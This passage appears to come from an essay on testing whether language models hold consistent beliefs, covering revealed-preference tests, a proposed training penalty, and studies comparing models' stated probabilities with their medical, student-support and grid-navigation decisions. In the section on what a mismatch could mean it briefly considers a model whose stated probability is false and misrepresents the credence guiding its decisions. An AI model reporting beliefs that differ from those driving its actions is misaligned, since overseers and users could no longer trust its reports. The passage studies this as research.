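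The size of a failure doesn't identify its source either. In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021), Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Saito let the credences, the prices or the utility weights of the states vary from one purchase to the next, and look for the smallest variation that makes the purchases fit. According to *Revealed Rationality*, they prove that the three kinds of variation are equivalent. In the weather example, it could equally be that, at the unequal prices, the agent's odds on rain were twice as high, it misjudged the relative price by a factor of two, or money in the rain counted for twice as much. To blame the credences, a tester needs some other reason to think that the utilities stayed the same.

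Passing the test also leaves an agent's credences uncertain. The civil servant who fears losing her job would pass, but the test would assign her the wrong credences. Zynda's objection that other belief functions fit the same choices remains unanswered.

People often fail tests of belief and utility together. Echenique, Imai and Saito ran such tests in *Decision Making under Uncertainty* and found that most people's choices fitted some utility function. Participants also responded to price changes in the direction expected utility predicts, but not to the degree it requires.

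### A penalty that nobody has tried

Andrews proposes using the condition to train language models, as he does with the arbitrage profit. The developer would give a model a series of budgets and prices, record its purchases and penalise it for failing the condition. Since the condition gives only a pass or a fail, he adds a measure of how far the purchases are from passing. He multiplies the larger payoff in each comparison by a number e between 0 and 1, and keeps the comparison only if that payoff is still larger. If E is the largest e at which the purchases pass, the penalty is 1 − E.

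The violation in the weather example depends on two comparisons, $220 with $160 and $350 with $250. The first drops out when e falls to 160/220, or about 0.73, so the penalty is 0.27. If the agent had bought 2.01 rain claims and 1.98 dry claims at the unequal prices, the penalty would have been only 0.015, but the smallest change in odds that could explain the purchases would still be a factor of two. Andrews prefers his measure for training because it falls gradually as the purchases get closer to passing.

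In August 2026, Andrews wrote that tests of this kind on language models "appear not to exist", and none seems to have appeared by early October. Other experiments come close. *Revealed Rationality* describes a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, who gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods. On an index where 1 means that some utility function fits all the choices, the model averaged more than 0.997. But the index doesn't test for stable credences, so the weather purchases would score 1. Buchanan and Foster told models the expected return and risk of every portfolio, so there were no unknown credences to infer.

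The full test will have to allow for chance in a language model's choices. Echenique and Saito's theorem concerns exact choices, and a model that samples its answers could fail because of one odd purchase.

### Adding a report to the choices

A tester can also ask a model for a probability and compare it with the model's choices, as Yamin and colleagues did in their medical study. In 2025, Pal and colleagues had already compared models' bets with their stated confidence, but without a formal account of when the two should agree.

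The medical study covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. It tested Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5 on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The decisions added information about the true diagnosis in all 16 combinations of model and task. Adding the decision to a prediction based on the probability reduced its squared error by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and 5 or 6 per cent for the other three. For two of those three, the average reduction was not clearly different from zero.

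Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did in nine combinations and clearly didn't in one, Llama on fever. The other six results were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed the same.

These tests don't require knowing the model's utilities. If a model passes both, then for some utility function it acts like a nearly rational agent whose credences are the stated probabilities. If its decisions add information about the diagnosis beyond those probabilities, no such utility function exists. The fault then seems to lie in the reports rather than the utilities, which the purchases alone couldn't show.

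However, the result assumes that the utility of a decision depends on no detail of the case except whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model places more value on treating older patients, and the probabilities it honestly reports give too little weight to age. Its decisions will then carry information about who is ill that its probabilities leave out, even though it has reported its credences correctly. Yamin and colleagues choose to count such a preference as part of the model's belief. They point out that without this restriction, a suitable utility function could explain any behaviour.

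They also tested whether the reports were coherent. Coherence requires the probability of an illness to equal the average of its probabilities given each possible value of another fact, weighted by how likely each value is. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. A model can therefore act fairly reliably on its stated probabilities even though a bettor could make a Dutch book against them.

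Another option is to tell the model which utilities to use. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tried this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), with six small models and 200 cases from 20 datasets. In one case, the model had to decide whether to offer academic support to a student who might drop out. Unnecessary support counted as a loss of 100, and failing to support a student who then dropped out counted as a loss of 1,000. The model should therefore have offered support if it thought the probability of dropping out was at least 100/1,100, or about 0.09.

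When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. Reasoning reduced this to between 5 and 8 per cent for three of the models. Without reasoning, the probabilities also differed by 0.16 to 0.24 from those the models had given before seeing any costs, allowing for random variation. The evidence was the same both times, and the cost of support has no bearing on whether a student will drop out.

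A decision that contradicts the model's stated probability suggests a mistake in applying the utilities. A probability that changes with the costs suggests that the stakes are affecting the model's belief, or at least its report. Training reduced both problems. In models trained to answer without reasoning, mistakes in applying the utilities increased mainly when the prompt framed the decision in an unfamiliar way, while probabilities shifted more with the costs when the subject was unfamiliar. This is some evidence that the two problems have different causes.

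The diagnosis still assumes that the model adopted the costs in the prompt. A model with its own aversion to intervening could honestly report a 20 per cent chance that the student will drop out and still withhold support.

### What a mismatch could mean

Suppose a model outputs a 30 per cent probability that a patient is ill, but decides on treatment as though the probability were 60 per cent. If its utilities don't explain the mismatch, we can interpret the mismatch in several ways.

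The report may be false, in which case the model has a credence of 0.6 that guides its decisions, and the stated figure misrepresents it. Yamin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning could teach a model to state distorted probabilities. The model's decisions should then agree with one another across different payoffs and descriptions, and only its reports should disagree with them. A report can also be informative but on the wrong scale. Smolin and Wilder suggest that this is true of some weaker models, which seem to have one underlying estimate across answer formats but convert it into numbers or choices inconsistently.

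The model may instead have separate belief-like states, one that guides its reports and another that guides its decisions. Each could be coherent on its own. A bettor who profited from the difference between them would then be in the same position as the bettor who traded with Ann and Ben.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found signs that a model can have information it doesn't act on. They had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but chose to move that way anyway. They also trained classifiers to estimate the model's position from its internal activity, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. After the model had reasoned, its moves fitted these estimates better. The average loss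 of value compared with the best available move fell from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the classifiers located the model less precisely after reasoning.

Those figures are rough, because the inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of moves in new positions before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, with four moves to choose from. Okcu and colleagues also found that editing the model's internal activity had a limited effect on its moves, but giving it the reasoning from another decision changed them. So the state that a classifier reads may not be the one that produces the action. This matters if, as Goldstein thinks, a belief must help to produce action.

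Smolin and Wilder's results are evidence against separate states for reports and decisions, at least in the tasks they studied. Their predictions didn't detectably improve when they inferred two numbers per case instead of a single degree of belief. If quite different states had produced the reports and the decisions, the second number should have improved the predictions.

The remaining possibility is that the model has no belief about the patient, and that the wording of the prompts produced both the 30 per cent and the decision to treat. Its answers to some prompts would then be a poor guide to its answers to others. Smolin and Wilder's weakest models come closest to this description, although even their answers weren't random. The description is much harder to apply to the strongest models. In one analysis, Smolin and Wilder worked out the relation between belief and choice from two subjects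 and two ways of describing the decision, then used it to predict the models' choices in a third subject with a third kind of description. The predictions were accurate for the strongest models.
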